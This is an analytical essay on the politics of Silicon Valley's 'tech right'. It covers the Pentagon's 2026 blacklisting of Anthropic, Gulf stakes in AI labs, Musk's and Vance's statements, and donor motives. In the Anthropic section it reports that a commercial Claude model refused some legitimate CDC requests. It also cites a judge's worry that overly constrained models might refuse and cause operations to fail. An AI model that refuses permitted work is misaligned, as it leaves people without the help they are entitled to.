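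Bria's team argues, in a passage quoted by jboy in *The Authoritarian Stack*, that the connections form a loop. Ideology justifies investment, "investment captures state power", and power brings contracts that make the companies indispensable. The profits then pay for more ideology. According to The Nerd Reich's *Tech‘s ‘Authoritarian Stack’*, the team concludes that corporate boards, rather than public law, set the rules in the resulting system.

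A map like this can show that a fund owns shares in a company, that an official used to work there, or that an agency signed a contract, which is useful to a reporter looking for conflicts of interest. But a connection doesn't show who influenced whom, or whether the contract would have gone to the same company anyway. The researchers also began with people they already suspected. The 245 actors form 29,890 possible pairs, and a similar search around Boeing or Lockheed Martin would probably turn up thousands of connections too. Without such a comparison, the density of the map is weak evidence of how unusual these companies are.

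Bria writes in *The Authoritarian Stack*, an article about the project, that a $10 billion Army deal "handed control" over battlefield intelligence and other functions to Palantir. The $10 billion is the most the Army may spend over ten years, and the deal replaced 75 existing agreements with one. Putting so much work in one contract could deepen the Army's reliance on Palantir, but officers still command the troops and Congress still approves the budget.

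A map drawn the same way in late 2025 could also have included Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract, a partnership with Palantir and an investment from Amazon. Within four months the Pentagon was trying to drive it out of the defence industry.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic is not part of the tech right. The company's Claude was the first leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention.

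That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. The account of what happened next comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept. He threatens to label it a supply chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without limits |
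| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates it a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco rules for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
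| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The label exists to keep saboteurs out of military equipment. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, no American company is known to have received it before.

The government argues that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, says a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Officials said that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it for an exception to one of its limits, which would be absurd in the middle of a battle. They also worried about what it might demand next. The government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic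 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Anthropic argues that Claude is not reliable enough to choose targets alone, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing laws were not written for. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also showed that it could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. Its limits on these two uses were promises in a contract that it had no technical means of enforcing.

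Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but thought the official explanation implausible. Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat. The day after the designation, his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic to say "we are very close here" on a new contract. By April officials were discussing how to use its newer model, Mythos.

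The appeals court considered a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

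Katsas's worry has some basis, since models sometimes refuse requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude rejected some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. But any company's model might refuse, and the military tests models before using them. The risk of refusal is a good reason to buy from several suppliers, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic even on civilian work.

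Both rulings stood in November 2026. Lin's order blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. The request for a rehearing was still pending, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). Seventeen former national security officials support the request, warning that the Washington ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

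### Who has the upper hand?

The Pentagon prevailed over Anthropic in practice because it could replace Claude, but doing so took more than seven months. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that, according to Michael in September, about 90% of the classified work had moved. Michael also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had completed the withdrawal more than a month after Hegseth's deadline.

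The replacements included OpenAI's models and Grok, made by Musk's xAI. The Pentagon had removed one supplier that set conditions, and it now relied on Musk for AI as well as for rockets and satellite links. Palantir also did well, because the Pentagon kept the company's Maven system, which analyses battlefield data, and changed the AI model inside it.

The government has had less success threatening SpaceX. When Trump and Musk fell out in June 2025, Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, then the only American spacecraft carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most too important to end. But SpaceX also needs the government, which licenses its launches and radio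 frequencies and is one of its largest customers.

The claim that these firms have captured the state is therefore too strong. Palantir and Anduril depend on government budgets more than the government depends on them. SpaceX and the government can each do the other serious harm, and in 2025 neither dared to. That balance offers ordinary citizens little protection, because a president and a company owner can settle their differences at the public's expense. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over a limit on surveilling Americans, and the companies that replaced it accepted terms allowing any lawful use. The limits on the government's use of AI to watch its own citizens now come mostly from laws that Congress wrote before such systems existed.

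## What ties them to authoritarian movements and governments?

The strongest ties are documented in Vance's and Musk's own words. Vance advised Trump to defy the courts, and Musk campaigned for Germany's far right. The largest sums come from the Gulf monarchies, but their funds own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Musk's xAI. Many of the other ties rest on meetings, house purchases or guesses about motive.

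### Vance and the courts

In his 2021 interview with the podcaster Jack Murphy, Vance urged Trump to replace civil servants with loyalists and mentioned "this guy Curtis Yarvin, who has written about some of these things". He said that when the courts tried to stop Trump, Trump should respond with a remark attributed to President Andrew Jackson, that the chief justice had made his ruling and could now enforce it himself. Historians doubt that Jackson ever said this.

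The interview is the best evidence of a link between neoreaction, Yarvin's anti-democratic school, and anyone in high office. In it, Vance named Yarvin and recommended that a president disobey judges. In 2024 he told Politico that the real constitutional crisis would be a court stopping an elected president from controlling his own staff. Vance did not adopt Yarvin's whole programme, which would abolish elections, but a president who chooses which rulings to obey has no legal limit on his power between elections.

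That February Vance had also told ABC News that, if he had been vice-president in January 2021, he would have asked several states Trump lost to submit rival slates of electors for Congress to choose between. A year later, after a judge kept DOGE out of Treasury systems, he wrote that judges "aren't allowed to control the executive's legitimate power", without saying who decides which powers are legitimate.

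### Support for Trump after January 2021

Everyone who backed Trump in 2024 knew that he had tried to reverse his 2020 defeat and that his supporters had attacked the Capitol. Andreessen and Horowitz said on their podcast in July 2024 that they endorsed him mainly because they objected to Biden's policies on crypto, AI and the taxation of unrealised gains. Horowitz told his staff that October that he would also donate to support Kamala Harris, an old friend. Musk endorsed Trump on the day that Trump was wounded by a gunman.

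These endorsements show that the investors were willing to support Trump despite the events of January 2021. They don't show that the investors wanted him to succeed in overturning the election, just as the 77 million votes he received in 2024 don't show that every voter did. Thiel gave Trump nothing in 2024, but his earlier donations to Blake Masters, a candidate in Arizona, are stronger evidence against him. Masters said in a 2021 campaign advertisement that he thought Trump had won in 2020, and Thiel gave him more money afterwards. Masters had also worked for Thiel for years, which may be a better explanation for the donations than agreement about the election.

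After Trump returned to office, several of the nine men supported him in his disputes with other institutions. In February 2025 Musk called for a wave of judicial impeachments and wrote of removing judges, "That is what it took to fix El Salvador." The New York Times reported that he then donated the legal maximum to seven Republicans in Congress who had backed impeaching judges. While Trump was suing CBS, Musk also wrote that the staff of the network's programme *60 Minutes* deserved "a long prison sentence".

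The Washington Post obtained messages in which Andreessen wrote that universities had "declared war on 70% of the country" and would "pay the price". Karp's Palantir started a fellowship for school-leavers in 2025 and advertised it as a way to skip debt and "indoctrination".

The clearest objections came from people outside the group of nine. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, which Tan now runs, accused Palantir in April 2025 of "building the infrastructure of the police state". In January 2026, after immigration agents shot and killed two people in Minneapolis, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the deportation agency was going too far. None of the nine seems to have objected publicly to Trump's treatment of courts, universities or the press. When Musk broke with Trump in June 2025, he complained about the cost of a tax bill. Their silence is weak evidence that they approve, especially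 for those whose companies depend on government contracts.

### Musk and the European far right

In December 2024, two months before Germany's national election, Musk wrote that "only the AfD can save Germany". Alternative for Germany (AfD) is an anti-immigration party that every other party in parliament refuses to govern with. Germany's domestic intelligence agency classed it as extremist in May 2025, then suspended the label while the party challenged it in court. Musk followed his post with a newspaper article, a live conversation on X with party leader Alice Weidel, and a video address to a rally, in which he said Germans paid too much attention to past guilt. Nine days before the vote, Vance told a conference in Munich that there was "no room for firewalls" against such parties, and then met Weidel.

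The campaign had little visible effect on the result. Polls put the AfD at about 19% just before Musk's first post, and it won 20.8%. Its vote had doubled since 2021, but nearly all of that growth came before he got involved. These figures could still hide a small effect, because a poll of 2,000 people that puts a party at 20% can easily be wrong by almost two points either way. Musk may also have made the party seem more respectable, which could matter more over several elections than in one.

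In Britain, Musk supported people further to the right than Nigel Farage, who leads the anti-immigration party Reform UK. In January 2025 he demanded the release of Tommy Robinson, an anti-Islam activist jailed for contempt of court. Farage kept his distance from Robinson, and Musk said that Reform needed a new leader. Robinson later said that Musk had paid his legal costs in another case. In September 2025 Musk spoke by video link to a huge London rally organised by Robinson. He said that "violence is coming" and that people must "fight back" or die, and he called for parliament to be dissolved.

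Reform won the most seats in the local elections of May 2025, even though Musk had turned on Farage four months earlier. Musk's London speech is still among the most serious evidence against him, because he told a crowd to expect violence and demanded the removal of an elected parliament.

### Bukele, Milei and Thiel's house in Buenos Aires

Critics often mention Nayib Bukele of El Salvador and Javier Milei of Argentina together, as Latin American presidents whom technology investors admire. Both won free elections, but only Bukele has since removed the main limits on his power. In 2021 his party dismissed the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, and their replacements let him run again despite a constitutional ban. Musk has praised this purge, which allowed Bukele to stay in office. Bukele has held tens of thousands of people under emergency powers since 2022, and in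 2025 his party abolished presidential term limits. In December 2025 his government agreed to put Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, into public schools with more than a million pupils, so Musk also has a commercial tie to an authoritarian government.

A friendship with Milei belongs in a different category from one with Bukele. Milei is an elected libertarian who wants a much smaller state, and Argentine voters can remove him in 2027. However, *Democracy Report 2026*, the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, includes Argentina among the countries where democracy is declining (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

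The Washington Times (2026), summarising a New York Times report, said that Thiel had bought a $12 million mansion in Buenos Aires, temporarily moved his family there and met Milei. People familiar with his plans cited taxes, nuclear war and the risks of AI as reasons for the move. One of them said the government had explored offering him residency or citizenship, but Milei's spokesman denied this. In *The global rich like Peter Thiel are eyeing the exit door*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes Argentina's effort to attract very rich investors with citizenship.

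It isn't clear how much Thiel has lived there. Reporters who watched the house for days in June found it apparently empty, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Peter Thiel's broken doorbell* (2026). Gizmodo reported that about a dozen protesters dressed as Gandalf marched to his neighbourhood with signs reading "You shall not pass", a joke about Palantir, which is named after the seeing-stones in Tolkien's novels.

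In August, opposition lawmakers held a five-hour hearing on Peter Thiel's interests in Argentina, which include a stake in the country's biggest oil exporter, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Peter Thiel becomes anti-Milei rallying cry for Argentina’s left* (2026). The same month, thousands of people protested against Milei's private property bill under the slogan "the homeland is not for sale", and police used tear gas and rubber bullets. The protest was not about Thiel, and Sasipornkarn (2026) notes in *Argentina* that the government had already dropped a clause on land purchases by foreigners.

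New Lines Magazine's *What Is Peter Thiel up to in Argentina?* interprets Thiel's move there as part of "a vision of political and economic control". The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Flees to Argentina* calls him one of Yarvin's "key followers" and suggests that he was taking Yarvin's advice to flee. Neither reading rests on anything Thiel has said about the move, and a rich man who fears taxes and nuclear war has ordinary reasons to buy a house in Argentina. The episode is better evidence about whether exit lets people escape politics, since the opposition in Argentina made Thiel an election issue within months.

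### Gulf money in the AI laboratories

The Gulf monarchies are the clearest case of authoritarian governments with a financial interest in AI companies. No elected body can remove their rulers, and V-Dem ranks Saudi Arabia among the least democratic countries in the world. The United Arab Emirates has invested most widely, mainly through MGX, which the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and the state fund Mubadala set up in 2024. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that MGX holds stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and that its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser.

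| Investor | Laboratory | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Joined the $6.6 billion round of 2024; bought employees' shares in October 2025 |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026; joined the $65 billion round that followed |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | xAI | Joined its last round before the merger with SpaceX |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Joined three rounds between September 2025 and mid-2026 |
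| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | Joined the round of December 2024 |
| Humain (backed by Saudi Arabia's state fund) | xAI | Put in $3 billion in early 2026, later converted into SpaceX shares |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI | Joined the round of December 2024 |

The OpenAI entries come from Arabian Business' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX participates in OpenAI’s record $6.6 billion fundraise* and Wamda (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) covers MGX's role at Anthropic, and Zawya covers the Qatari stake in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) covers the investments in xAI.

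Gulf investors also helped finance Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Qatar's fund put in $375 million, and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal kept his existing stake instead of selling it. Venture firms take Gulf money too. In 2023 Sanabil, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's state fund, named Andreessen Horowitz among the firms it invests with. At a Saudi-backed conference in Miami that year, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz compared the kingdom to a start-up and said of its founder, "you call him his royal highness".

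Few of the contracts are public, so their full terms are unknown. At Anthropic, shares alone give outside investors little control. Before the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. In the next round, at a valuation of $965 billion, even $1 billion would have bought only about 0.1% of the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the share prospectus that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares.

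Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $900 billion in its next funding round, not counting the new money raised, so $500 million invested in February would have become about $1.2 billion within months. When the company's shares began trading in November, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) listed MGX among the main beneficiaries.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had foreseen this. In July 2025 WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* published a message he had sent to staff. He admitted that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on, and that the company needed the capital to keep up with its rivals. The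 American Bazaar quotes him as wanting the investment to be "narrowly scoped, purely financial". Anthropic had earlier refused Saudi money. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts the memo with his earlier argument that "Democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives.

Amodei is right that one company's refusal would not keep the Gulf states out of AI, because they could buy larger stakes in its competitors. But every laboratory can make that argument, and together the laboratories have given the Gulf states a share in all of them. Amodei also conceded in the memo that investors who might fund a company's next round gain some "soft power" over it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand, so the company has strong reasons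 to keep large investors happy. Its stock market listing should help by giving it more places to raise money. No public evidence shows that a Gulf fund has changed any laboratory's policy.

OpenAI has defended its Gulf partnerships in more patriotic terms. MGX helped finance Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI presented such projects as a way to spread "democratic AI" in cooperation with the American government, so that other countries would not build on Chinese technology. The argument about competition with China is reasonable, but "democratic" is a strange word for a project with an absolute monarchy.

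Shared investors are poor evidence of shared politics. According to Institutional Investor, Thiel's Founders Fund and MGX both invested in Anthropic's February round. Their investment does not make Anthropic part of the tech right, whose leading figure in the White House had accused the company of scaremongering four months earlier.

### Do tech fortunes and democratic decline go together?

In *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs*, the economist Wim Naudé (2025) claims to have found a "strong correlation" between inequality, the rise of technology billionaires and the erosion of democracy. He compares the Forbes list of billionaires with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy scores for the ten countries with the most billionaires, and finds that the number of billionaires rose over time as the average democracy score fell. He also describes each country's record in a table, using terms such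 as "stable" or "severe decline". Technology's share of the world's billionaires rose from 3% in 2001 to over 13% in 2024.

Naudé gives no correlation coefficient or regression, so the size of the relationship is unknown. A coefficient would not have helped much, because any two quantities that each move steadily in one direction over the same years will be strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated. Solar panel sales, for example, also rose while democracy scores fell. A better test would be whether democracy declined faster in the years and countries where technology fortunes grew faster, after allowing for other causes.

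The choice of countries creates another problem. Naudé writes mainly about the West, but he weights the democracy scores by population, and about three-quarters of the people in his ten countries live in India and China, compared with about 9% in the United States. The weighted score therefore mostly reflects those two countries. Inflation also pushes up the number of billionaires, since a billion dollars in 2024 bought only what about $565 million did in 2001.

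The table doesn't fit the theory well either. China was an autocracy long before it had any technology billionaires, and Beijing crushed Hong Kong's freedoms for its own reasons. Germany and Canada have many billionaires and stable democracies. Naudé suggests that their fortunes come from older industries, so the type of billionaire may matter more than the number. He may be right, but he reached this explanation after seeing the exceptions, and two countries are too few to test it. Sweden, outside his sample, has many billionaires for its size, several of them from technology, and V-Dem ranks it among the world's three most democratic countries.

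The causation could also run the other way, because a government that escapes scrutiny can enrich its friends. Naudé thinks the two reinforce each other. He cites stronger research by Eli Rau and Susan Stokes, who found in 2025 that democracy is more likely to erode in countries with unequal incomes. Their explanation is that resentful voters elect leaders who weaken democracy, which doesn't depend on what technology billionaires want.

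### How far has American democracy declined?

V-Dem scores countries from 0 to 1 on a liberal democracy index, which covers free elections, civil rights and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the government. Thousands of experts answer questions about each country, and a statistical model combines their answers. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Most of that fall, 0.18, came in 2025, when the country's rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179. Nord and colleagues call the 2025 fall the largest one-year drop in American history and no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy.

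| Part of the index | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set by Congress | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Limits set by the courts | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The main reason Nord and colleagues give is that Congress stopped checking the president. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. He cancelled spending that Congress had approved and dismissed the inspectors who look for waste and abuse in government departments. They also cite his pardons for about 1,500 people convicted over the Capitol attack, his lawsuits against newspapers and his pressure on universities.

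Expert scores have a weakness, because the alarming news that everyone reads may also sway the experts. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little sign of the worldwide decline in democracy that experts reported. V-Dem's score for American elections is also still based on the 2024 vote, which it considered free and fair. Its next report will have to account for midterms in which the president's party lost several Senate seats.

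Even if the scores are right, most of the decline comes from what Trump did and what Congress allowed. Nord and colleagues mention technology owners only occasionally, such as when they discuss DOGE or Jeff Bezos's decision to stop The Washington Post from endorsing Harris. Investors who helped elect Trump share some responsibility for the results, but so do many other donors and voters.

### The ties, graded

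The table applies the four grades of evidence introduced at the start, from a person's own words down to critics' inferences.

| Tie | Grade | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vance named Yarvin and advised Trump to defy the courts | Stated | He has not called for an end to elections |
| Musk praised El Salvador's removal of judges as a model | Stated | Impeaching judges is legal in the United States |
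| Musk campaigned for the AfD | Stated | The party competes in elections, and its vote barely moved |
| Musk told a London rally that violence was coming and called for parliament's dissolution | Stated | He did not name a target for violence |
| Horowitz praised Saudi Arabia's ruler as a founder | Stated | One remark to an audience of investors |
| Thiel financed Masters, who said Trump had won in 2020 | Funded | Masters was a long-standing employee |
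| Musk paid Robinson's legal costs | Funded | The claim comes from Robinson |
| Musk, Andreessen, Horowitz and Sacks backed Trump after January 2021 | Funded | They also had commercial reasons |
| Gulf states bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Funded, by the governments | No public evidence that they changed company policy |
| xAI agreed to supply El Salvador's schools | Associated | It may be an ordinary business deal |
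| Thiel met Milei and bought a house in Buenos Aires | Associated | Milei leads an elected government |
| Thiel moved on Yarvin's advice | Inferred | He has not said so |
| Technology fortunes cause democratic decline | Inferred | Naudé shows two trends, not a cause |

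## Is it ideology or self-interest, and how typical are they?

Business interest explains most of the investors' move to Trump in 2024. Fear of whoever holds power better explains the behaviour of the heads of the largest technology companies, who moved towards him after he won and away when his party lost in 2026. Political conviction is a better explanation for Thiel and Musk than for the rest. None of them is typical of the industry, where hundreds of venture capitalists publicly backed Kamala Harris.

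### Four explanations

| Explanation | What the investors wanted | What they should have done if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | A different political order, or a faster path to machine minds | Kept to their side when it cost them money or looked like losing |
| Business interest | Lighter rules on crypto, mergers and AI, and lower taxes | Moved when policies changed, and funded either party in return for good terms |
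| Resentment | Relief from critical employees and journalists | Moved after quarrels with them, and attacked universities and newspapers even without a profit in it |
| Insurance | Safety from a president who punishes opponents | Moved when the odds changed, towards whoever was winning |

Several of these explanations can be true of one person. The business grievances were real. Under Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that many crypto tokens were securities, which companies must register before selling, and in 2023 it sued Coinbase on those grounds. Merger policy mattered because a venture fund usually gets its money back when a start-up sells shares to the public or a larger company buys it. When Lina Khan made it harder for Amazon or Meta to buy companies, she also removed some of the most likely buyers for the funds' start-ups.

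### The reasons Andreessen and Horowitz gave

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They wrote that their firm's political work was "entirely focused on defending Little Tech", their name for these companies. Eleven days later they endorsed Trump on their podcast. Their three main arguments were about taxes, AI and crypto, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024) reported that they seemed to take crypto most personally. Andreessen called Biden's crypto policy "a brutal assault on a nascent industry".

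The tax argument concerned unrealised gains, or increases in the value of things a person still owns. Biden's Treasury had proposed a minimum tax of 25% on households worth more than $100 million, counting such gains as income. If a founder's shares in a private company rose from $200 million to $600 million in a year, the founder could owe $100 million without having received any cash. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, thought this could endanger entire business models. The proposal was milder than that suggests, because it let people whose wealth was mostly in private companies put off much of the tax in return for a later charge. It also had no chance of passing while Republicans controlled the House.

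An investor who wanted to end democracy would be unlikely to say so publicly, and might cite lower taxes as a more respectable aim. But observers who disagree about the two men's politics mostly accept that money was the motive. A critic at Tech Policy Press mocked Andreessen for noticing fifty years of slow productivity growth only when his own portfolio was under threat. The economist Noah Smith, who is friendlier to the industry, put taxes and regulation first among several causes in Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*. He compared the shift to the late 1970s, when American businesses moved right in reaction to new environmental and consumer rules. On that view, the tech right is a fairly ordinary episode in American business history.

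### What the timing shows

The sequence of events is good evidence that business interest motivated these investors. Most of them came to support Trump after he had reversed his position on crypto. He called bitcoin a scam in 2021, but by May 2024 he was courting crypto owners. On 8 July his party adopted a platform that promised to end the "crackdown" on crypto and repeal Biden's AI order, and Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him the following week. In February 2025 his SEC dropped its case against Coinbase.

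This evidence is not conclusive, because Trump's chances improved in the same weeks. Biden had a disastrous debate on 27 June, and Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) noted that the endorsements came just after the attempt on Trump's life and his choice of Vance. Wanting good policy or wanting to back the winner would each have led an investor to endorse Trump that July.

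The men's earlier records are better evidence of whether they acted from ideology or self-interest. Thiel spoke for Trump at the 2016 Republican convention and gave him $1.25 million that October, when most forecasters expected him to lose. In 2024, when Trump's chances were much better, Thiel gave him nothing. A donor seeking influence with the likely winner would have done the reverse. Andreessen and Sacks backed Mitt Romney in 2012, and Andreessen supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. Andreessen was thus open to Republicans long before 2024, but his record shows no sign of a lasting attachment to Trump. The New York Review of Books points out that most of Trump's new supporters in the industry had once opposed him.

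Resentment has a longer history. In *How liberals lost tech*, McGillis (2026) disputes the common view that the break began with Biden. In January 2025 Andreessen told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that elite universities had been sending companies radical young employees for more than a decade. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, thinks lost admiration matters too. He recalls that in 2011 three times as many Americans called technology companies more trustworthy than average as called them less trustworthy. Researchers at the Brookings Institution later found that confidence had fallen further in these companies than in any other kind of institution.

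Resentment was probably not the main cause, because most of the large donations came six years after employees at Google and elsewhere were in open revolt around 2018. It is still the best explanation for Andreessen's hostility to universities, which do little harm to his investments and train many of the people his companies hire. Resentment probably also made him and others more willing to leave the Democrats once Trump offered them something.

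### Who moved when the odds changed?

The heads of the largest companies seem to have sought Trump's favour mainly to protect themselves and their businesses. In a book published in September 2024, Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg with life in prison if he interfered in the election. After Trump won, Meta gave $1 million to his inauguration and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump said he "probably" was.

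Altman's record looks similar. Fortune (2024) found in federal records that he had donated a six-figure sum to Biden's campaign committee. He then gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and by July 2025 he was calling himself "politically homeless" (Fortune, 2025). On election night in November 2026 he posted that "people should always be in control of the future". In *Big Tech’s Left Turn*, Passantino (2026) reads this as a gesture to the Democrats, but that is a guess, since Altman had already talked about AI safety for years.

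Companies began preparing for a Democratic victory months before it happened. In August 2026, Raw Story's *Trump megadonors in panic mode as GOP stares down midterm disaster* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that large donors, many of them technology firms, expected retaliation. By late October, technology and defence companies were rushing to court Democrats, according to Raw Story's *Panicked phone calls fly from Trump’s corporate allies after ‘cardinal sin’* (2026). That month Meta parted with Joel Kaplan, the Republican who had managed its relations with Trump.

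A week after the vote, Karp told Politico that he had been a Democrat his whole life and that Palantir's products were "essentially progressive". Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026) reports that he also said the Democrats had corrected themselves enough in 2026 to win back his support in 2028. Karp had indeed called himself a man of the left long before Trump. But in the spring, Passantino notes, he had cheerfully predicted that AI would reduce the power of "highly educated, often female voters, who vote mostly Democrat". Self-interest may also explain his shift, since Palantir depends on government contracts and Congress was about to change hands.

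Musk is harder to classify. On 18 November he told a New York Times conference that he was "not MAGA" and saw "positives and negatives in both parties". On election day he had urged his followers to "Vote red today!" and deleted the post within hours, according to Passantino. He has good reason to improve relations with Democrats. Two Democratic senators have written asking him to preserve documents about Starlink service in Ukraine. They cannot yet compel him, but their party can issue subpoenas from January.

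His spending before the election, however, does not look like insurance. He gave $446 million to help Republicans in the 2026 midterms, the most any donor has given in one election cycle, according to Heer (2026), in *Don’t Be Fooled by Elon Musk’s Big Pivot*. Ecarma (2026), in *Musk*, puts his total since 2024 at $764 million. Heer observes that rich donors traditionally give to both parties so that they have friends whoever wins, but Musk and others did not. A Republican defeat already looked likely between July and mid-October, when Musk gave at least $276 million, according to Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*. He may have believed in the cause, and he may also have calculated that his companies had so much to lose from Democratic investigations that even a poor chance of preventing them was worth the money.

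People can also support Republicans as insurance. Shultz focuses on Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic who began giving to Republican causes while the Trump administration was trying to drive his company out of defence work. Brown may agree with the causes, but the timing is also consistent with wanting a hearing in the White House.

New technology-backed committees spent tens of millions of dollars in California in 2026 to help moderate Democrats against more progressive ones, and nearly all of their candidates won, according to CalMatters' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026). Fewer than a fifth of elected officials in Silicon Valley are Republicans, according to UnHerd, so a donor who wants lighter AI rules or no billionaire tax has to find Democrats who agree. In Congress, Fairshake supported both parties. Donors who cared mainly about ending liberal democracy would have little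 reason to help elect moderate Democrats to a state legislature.

### What founders believed in 2017

The best study of the industry's politics predates these events. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) analysed a survey of more than 600 technology company founders, drawn from a commercial database of companies that had raised a first large round of venture capital. They put similar questions to ordinary voters and to donors from both parties. The typical founder surveyed was a millionaire running a company with 100 employees, according to Good Authority, a political science site. Together, the respondents' companies had raised $19.6 billion.

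The founders were liberal on most subjects, including trade, immigration and social issues. About three-quarters wanted higher taxes on people earning more than $250,000, and 82% supported universal health care, according to a summary by the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank. Asked whether they would like to live in a society where government provided only defence and policing, 23.5% said yes, compared with 44% of Democratic voters. Few of them, then, shared the wish to escape government that Thiel had described in 2009.

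Regulation was the exception. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Broockman and Malhotra described the founders as more conservative on regulation than most Republicans. Some 74% of the founders also wanted trade unions to have less political influence, compared with 33% of Democratic voters and 18% of Democratic donors.

In an article for Brookings, Ferenstein raised the possibility that technology founders were liberal only where their own interests were not at stake. Their support for higher taxes is weak evidence against this, because a founder's fortune is mostly in shares, which an income tax does not touch until the founder sells. Biden's proposal would have taxed gains on shares that founders had not sold. A founder could therefore have supported taxing high salaries in 2017 and opposed Biden's tax in 2024 without changing any opinion.

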